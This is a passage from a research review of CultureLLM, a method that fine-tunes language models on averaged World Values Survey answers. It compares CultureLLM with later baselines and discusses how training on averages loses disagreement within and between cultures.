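After training on NormAd alone, Gemma gave invalid replies to 83% of the MMLU questions and scored 8. Adding the survey questions to the training data eliminated the invalid replies and raised the score to 55. The same addition raised Llama's score from 20 to 50. The survey questions contain no biology or mathematics, so they must have helped by giving the models practice with multiple choice.

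### Later tests that use CultureLLM as a baseline

Three papers from 2026 compare CultureLLM with their own new methods. Poor results for CultureLLM would make those methods look better, so its gains in these tests are more informative than its losses.

In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Binchi Zhang and colleagues propose CultureManager, which searches the web for material about a culture, turns it into training examples in the format of the target task, and trains an adapter for each culture. They repeated each training run five times with different random seeds. In *C-Mining*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for concepts that don't line up across languages in a multilingual model, such as the Chinese *jianghu*, and build training data around them. In *CAReDiO*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026) use language models to write and refine questions and answers until they are typical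 of a culture and different from its neighbours'. Jindong Wang and Xing Xie, who worked on CultureLLM, also co-wrote *CAReDiO*.

The table below gives results for CultureLLM's data in these papers. The first two rows are averages over five cultures.

| New method in the paper | Base model | Test | Untrained | With CultureLLM data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureManager | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ten of CultureLLM's own tests | 40.3 | 47.9 |
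| CultureManager | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CulturalBench-Hard | 42.2 | 53.1 |
| C-Mining | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CulturalBench-Hard | 34.8 | 39.0 |
| C-Mining | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CultureScope | 80.6 | 77.8 |
| C-Mining | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SAGE | 93.2 | 90.0 |
| C-Mining | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BLEnD | 77.1 | 74.8 |
| CAReDiO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CulturalBench-Hard | 38.9 | 34.8 |
| CAReDiO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GlobalOpinionQA | 53.3 | 57.1 |
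| CAReDiO | Gemma-3-27B | GlobalOpinionQA | 51.8 | 58.2 |

CulturalBench-Hard consists of true-or-false questions about local customs, such as food and etiquette. All three teams used it to test the same version of Qwen fine-tuned on CultureLLM's data, and they found gains of 11 and 4 points and a loss of 4. The teams covered different countries and scored the answers differently, and their disagreement suggests that such details matter about as much as the training data. Chance also matters, since CultureLLM's scores on a Chinese test for gender bias averaged 17.0 in CultureManager's five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.0. Adilazuarda and colleagues describe using only one fixed seed.

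The first row of the table contradicts *From Surveys to Narratives*, where the same Llama model got worse. Zhang and colleagues used only ten of the tests and asked for a reply of 1 or 0, which may account for the difference. Their result is good evidence that CultureLLM's training can raise moderation scores on a second family of models, with gains in four cultures out of five, but not that values are the cause. An adapter trained on all five cultures' answers averaged 50.2, slightly more than the separate ones. A system prompt with no training averaged 48.7, and on one Arabic test it raised F1 from 38.7 to 76.2, well above CultureLLM's 63.6, so the untrained model evidently already had enough knowledge to do the task.

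CultureManager averaged 54.9 on these ten tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training data that fit the task. That explanation fits the other evidence, but CultureManager also had the advantage of using a tenth of each test's comments, without labels, as examples of the format.

The best evidence that CultureLLM teaches models something about cultures comes from GlobalOpinionQA, where a model predicts a country's most common answer to questions from other opinion surveys. Yao and colleagues removed the World Values Survey questions from this test to avoid overlap with the training data. CultureLLM's data raised Qwen's score by 3.8 points and Gemma's by 6.3, and both models scored higher than they did with a simple role-play prompt, by 1.3 and 3.3 points. Practice with multiple-choice questions could explain part of the gain, but the gain is also consistent with the models having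 learned opinions that carry over to new questions. On CulturalBench, CultureLLM's data slightly lowered both models' scores. Across all the tests, CultureLLM averaged 58.3 on Qwen and 68.1 on Gemma, a little below the role-play prompt's 59.4 and 68.6. Learning to predict survey answers therefore seems to help much more with other surveys than with the other tests.

### Simulated conversations

Some of the same researchers, including Cheng Li, Jindong Wang and Xing Xie, soon moved away from training on survey answers alone. Their CulturePark, also presented at NeurIPS 2024, has language models play people from different cultures and discuss questions like those in the survey. The opinions and reasons from these conversations become training data. This gives a model more to learn from than an option number, but the data also contains the cultural biases of the models that generate the conversations.

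In Yao and colleagues' comparison, CulturePark averaged 56.6 on Qwen and 68.7 on Gemma, so it did worse than CultureLLM on one model and slightly better on the other. They also measured how specific the CulturePark models for China, Japan and Korea were to their own countries, by subtracting each model's accuracy on the other two countries from its accuracy on its own. The average difference was 2.4 points, compared with 5.3 for CAReDiO. This is a better measure than C-DIST because three identical models would average zero.

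CLCA, the method in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, also uses role-play, but starts from social situations instead of survey questions. Language models act out scenes adapted to a culture, and the model being trained learns from the conversations and the intentions behind them. The method is based on the idea that people absorb norms by taking part in social life. The paper measures success by agreement with WVS answers, so it tests whether learning from behaviour improves a model's stated opinions, whereas CultureLLM depends on training on stated opinions to improve behaviour.

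### Newer models

The 2026 papers used CultureLLM's data to train only models from 2024 and 2025. Zeng and colleagues trained the newer Qwen3-32B only on their own data, and Yao and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5, so they only prompted it. Asking GPT-5 to play a person from the culture raised its agreement with WVS answers from 62.4 to 70.4. Training Gemma-3-27B on CultureLLM's data raised its agreement only from 64.8 to 67.0, even though those data come from the survey itself.

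## Whether average survey answers can stand for a culture

A model that predicts World Values Survey answers well has learned about a culture only to the extent that those answers describe it. CultureLLM represents each culture by a language, each language by one or two countries, and the people of those countries by one average answer per question, losing information at each step.

### Language and country as stand-ins for culture

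For Arabic, Li and colleagues averaged the answers from Jordan and Iraq, although the survey's seventh wave also covered Morocco and Tunisia. The comments in the Arabic tests could come from any Arabic-speaking country. The mismatch between survey and test data is clearer for Bengali, where the survey answers come from Bangladesh but two of the six test sets consist of comments in Indian Bengali. Some of the seed questions are about religion, and Bangladesh is mostly Muslim while the Indian state of West Bengal is mostly Hindu.

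Li and colleagues agree that language is only part of culture. They argue that language is as reasonable a boundary as region or religion, because scholars see cultural boundaries as fluid, and that earlier studies of language models also divide cultures by language. They add that most test sets are sorted by language, so there would be no benchmark for a Moroccan or Jordanian model. They checked by hand that countries sharing a language gave consistent answers, and suggest training separate models in future where answers differ widely.

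The argument that cultural boundaries are fluid counts against CultureLLM's use of language alone to separate cultures. Werner Delanoy, one of the scholars CultureLLM cites for this argument, criticises rigid boundaries and wants researchers to consider ethnicity, language, religion and economic conditions together. The lack of benchmarks is a better reason, but it only explains why the tests were divided by language. It doesn't show that Jordan and Iraq are typical of Arabic speakers. The consistency check could have helped to show this, but CultureLLM doesn't report how far apart two countries' answers had to be to count as inconsistent.

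They are right that dividing by language is common. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers instead used measurable proxies for it: 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. The review's first author, M. Farid Adilazuarda, later led the re-test of CultureLLM in *From Surveys to Narratives*. The review doesn't cover methods for changing models, so it doesn't assess CultureLLM.

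The reviewers' criticism is fairly mild. They consider proxies sensible because nobody can measure a whole culture directly, but they want researchers to name the proxy and the part of culture it covers. CultureLLM does this reasonably well, since it discusses the choice of language and says that it focuses on values. The reviewers also describe anthropology's distinction between thin description, which is an outsider's report of what a group believes, and thick description, which includes the group's own explanations. An average survey answer is a very thin description, because "Disagree" doesn't show why people disagree or what they would say about a case that the question didn't mention.

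### What an average leaves out

Suppose half of a population answers 1 (strongly agree) and the other half answers 4 (strongly disagree). The average is 2.5, and the CultureLLM paper doesn't say how such an average becomes a training answer. Rounding would train the model on 2 or 3, a mild opinion that nobody in this population holds. Using the most common answer doesn't help either, because the two answers are tied.

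A population split evenly between 2 and 3 also averages 2.5, although its members hardly disagree. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers spread around their average, is 1.5 in the first population and 0.5 in the second. With rounding, CultureLLM would be trained on the same answer for both.

Real answers are usually less polarised, but only half of the American respondents gave the most common answer about making one's parents proud.

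Averaging answers across countries makes the least sense for the 16 seed questions about local conditions. Jordan and Iraq hold separate elections, so an average of their answers about vote counting describes neither country. The same is true of Mexico and Argentina.

Training on average answers teaches the model to give a single answer even where respondents disagreed. Language models normally learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for each example is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives the recorded answer y. In CultureLLM's data, a seed question and its ten rewordings all have the same answer for a given culture, so the loss is smallest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. If the data instead held individual respondents' answers, with 60% choosing 1 and 40% choosing 4, the loss would be smallest at p(1) = 0.6 and p(4) = 0.4, and sampling from that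 model would reproduce the split. A model could therefore, in principle, learn how a population divides from individual answers, but not from averages.

### Measuring the loss of disagreement

Two studies from 2026 measured how much a model's answers still vary after fine-tuning on the survey. Both used individual respondents' answers as training data and neither tested CultureLLM, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

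Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models descriptions of real respondents from twelve countries, each about 60 words long and covering age, sex, religion and general outlook. The models had to predict how each person answered. Fine-tuning used 15 survey questions, and the test used 10,000 answers to six others. Besides accuracy, Ziaei measured dispersion retention,

σᵣ = σ(model's answers) / σ(human answers),

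where σ is the standard deviation of the answers to one question in one country. The reported figure is an average over questions and countries. A value of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and 0 means that the model always gives the same answer.

| Model or rule | Accuracy | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 |
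| Tulu 3 70B, after preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| The same model, after survey training | 57.9% | 0.50 |
| Always the question's commonest answer | 52.6% | 0 |
| Always the commonest answer in that country | 63.2% | 0 |

Tulu 3 is a series of models built from the Llama base model, so the first four rows show one model at successive stages of training. The survey-trained version was the most accurate of the 16 that Ziaei tested, but its answers had only half the spread of human answers. It was just 5.3 points more accurate than always giving the most common answer to each question.

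The last row is the closest to what CultureLLM aims for. A model that had learned to give the most common answer in each country would be more accurate than any of Ziaei's models, even without a description of the respondent, but its answers would not vary within a country. (The 63.2% is slightly inflated, because Ziaei calculated the most common answers from the same data used for scoring.) A high score for predicting survey answers therefore doesn't show that a model knows how much people disagree.

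Instruction tuning caused most of the loss of variety in the model's answers, and the survey training that followed caused only a small part. The base model's answers varied more than people's do, so some of the lost variety was probably noise. GPT-3.5 had also been instruction-tuned before Li and colleagues fine-tuned it, so its answers may already have varied little.

Some loss of spread is also expected, because a 60-word description doesn't determine a person's opinions. Ziaei estimates that an ideal predictor, giving the expected answer for each description, would keep only about 0.31 of the spread, less than the half kept here. Despite losing spread, the survey-trained model came closer to the overall distribution of human answers than it had been before training.

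The results for individual countries are more worrying. The survey-trained model kept 70% to 87% of the spread in the five Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria, 16% in Ethiopia and 25% in Kenya. All three African figures are below what the ideal predictor would keep there, so the model missed differences that the descriptions revealed. One question asked whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents, but the Kenyan average was 3.44. GPT-4o, which had no survey training, also gave the same answer every time, so general chatbot training can produce this result by itself.

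Ziaei's experiments with a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, come closest to testing CultureLLM's kind of target. In one, Ziaei rewarded the model for giving answers that were popular in the respondent's country, so the most common answer always earned the highest reward. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, but dispersion retention fell from 0.73 to 0.21. In another, Ziaei trained the model on individual respondents' answers, using the same kind of supervised training as CultureLLM. Accuracy rose to 52.9%, and dispersion retention fell only to 0.68. The experiments differed in training technique as well as target, but the results fit the idea that aiming for a country's typical answer reduces variety much more than learning from individuals does.

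### Differences between countries

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), who are not the team behind CultureManager, studied differences between countries. They fine-tuned six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on answers from 14 countries, then asked the models to answer as particular respondents. Their similarity score for two answers a and b on an ordered scale with k options is 1 − |a − b|/(k − 1). Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and the matching respondents' answers, multiplied by 100. Diversity is 100 minus the average similarity, also multiplied by 100, between the model's answers for respondents from different countries.

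Alignment rose in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity ranged from 17.5 to 31.2 before training and fell below 11 afterwards, compared with 37.9 for the human respondents. The models also used fewer of the available options than people did, averaging 1.1 to 1.7 per question compared with 3.6.

The human diversity score of 37.9 is a demanding standard for a model of cultures because it includes disagreement among individuals. If two countries were both split evenly between 1 and 4 on a four-point scale, a person from each would give opposite answers half the time. The diversity score would be 50, even though the two countries had the same mix of opinions. A model that correctly gave each country's typical answer would score 0. Diversity did fall, but the score can't show how much of the fall comes from losing differences between cultures and how much from losing differences within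 them.

On one question, nearly all of the fine-tuned models failed to learn even the typical answer. Asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of the human respondents said "trust somewhat", but these models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models chose a cautious middle option close to most people's answers, but always answering "trust somewhat" would have been closer on average.

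Zhang and colleagues propose that the models lose diversity because fine-tuning can change only a narrow part of their internal activity, which leaves no room for less common views. They compared the most active neurons before and after training and found that, in most cases, less than 10% of the original group remained among the most active. They acknowledge that this isn't a rigorous causal test. It shows that the models process the questions differently after training, but not that a lack of room caused the loss of diversity. A simpler possibility is that a short description of a respondent predicts opinions poorly, so the model learns to give a safe guess.

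These results are more relevant to the pooled CultureLLM-One than to the culture-specific models. But the tests of mismatched adapters in *From Surveys to Narratives* showed that separate training doesn't guarantee distinct models.

Country averages can also hide groups that a model represents badly. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, divided respondents in three countries into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They fine-tuned Bielik-11B, a Polish model, on the five groups whose answers it matched worst. The match improved for all five, but older Chinese people replaced older Americans as the worst-matched groups. Training that improves the match for some groups can worsen it for others, and an overall average may not show this.

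### Whether a moderator needs to know about disagreement

A defender of CultureLLM could reply that a content moderator only has to decide whether a comment is offensive, not simulate a population, and that the classification tests require just one decision per comment. Reproducing the spread of opinion in a culture is a disadvantage for this purpose. If 80% of a culture's members find a comment offensive, a model that always flags it will match a randomly chosen member's judgment 80% of the time. A model that flags it in 80% of cases will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

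The reply is less convincing when people are closely divided. Majorities of 51% and 99% can produce the same training answer, so a model can't learn from CultureLLM's data which issues are contested. An automated moderator could use that knowledge to send difficult comments to a human. The same problem appears in two German test sets that contain the same tweets, labelled by different experts. Where the experts disagreed, a model that gives one answer must be wrong in one of the sets.

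The people a comment insults may also belong to a minority whose views barely affect the average. One seed question is about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and one of the Portuguese tests is on detecting homophobia. If opinions carry over to moderation, as Li and colleagues believe, training on the answers of a disapproving majority could make a model more tolerant of homophobic comments. The model might then reflect the majority's norms accurately but still be a bad moderator for the people it is supposed to protect.

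Li and colleagues also want CultureLLM to do more than moderate content, since they count its definite opinions in the open-ended test as an advantage. But when a question divides a country, an answer with several perspectives, like GPT-3.5's, may well describe that country's culture better.

### What survey questions can show about a model

Researchers often judge a model's values by how closely its answers match those of survey respondents, and the result depends heavily on how they ask the questions. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four models in English, German and Czech. The models either gave only a number or explained their reasoning first. Libovický also compared greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, with random sampling.

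For Mistral, one of the four, the choice had a large effect. When the model reasoned first and Libovický sampled its replies, the mean squared difference from the American averages was 0.022, with all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. That is about the difference between two Western countries. With greedy decoding, the figure was 0.188, nearly three times the difference between Germany and Iran. The model was the same in both cases, so a single agreement score is weak evidence of its values unless other methods give a similar result.

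Matching the averages is also not enough, because people's opinions on different questions are related. Someone who wants religion to have a larger role in society, for instance, may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, across respondents for the human data and across repeated conversations for the models. The distance between two countries' sets of correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral's distance from the American set was 1.62, in the same set-up that had matched the American averages best, and its answers were more strongly correlated than people's. Repeated conversations with one model are an imperfect substitute for a sample of people, so the comparison may exaggerate this difference.

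CultureLLM's training data contain no information about how people's answers to different questions are related, because Li and colleagues averaged each question separately. If opinions on religion and on working mothers went together in one country and were unrelated in another, but the average answers were the same, CultureLLM would receive identical training data for both countries.

Libovický also points out that surveys rest on the assumption that people's answers reflect how they behave. This assumption may not hold for a language model, which may endorse a value when asked about it and then write text that conflicts with it. Libovický knows of no method for dealing with this. Even a model that matched every survey answer would therefore need separate tests on the tasks people use it for.
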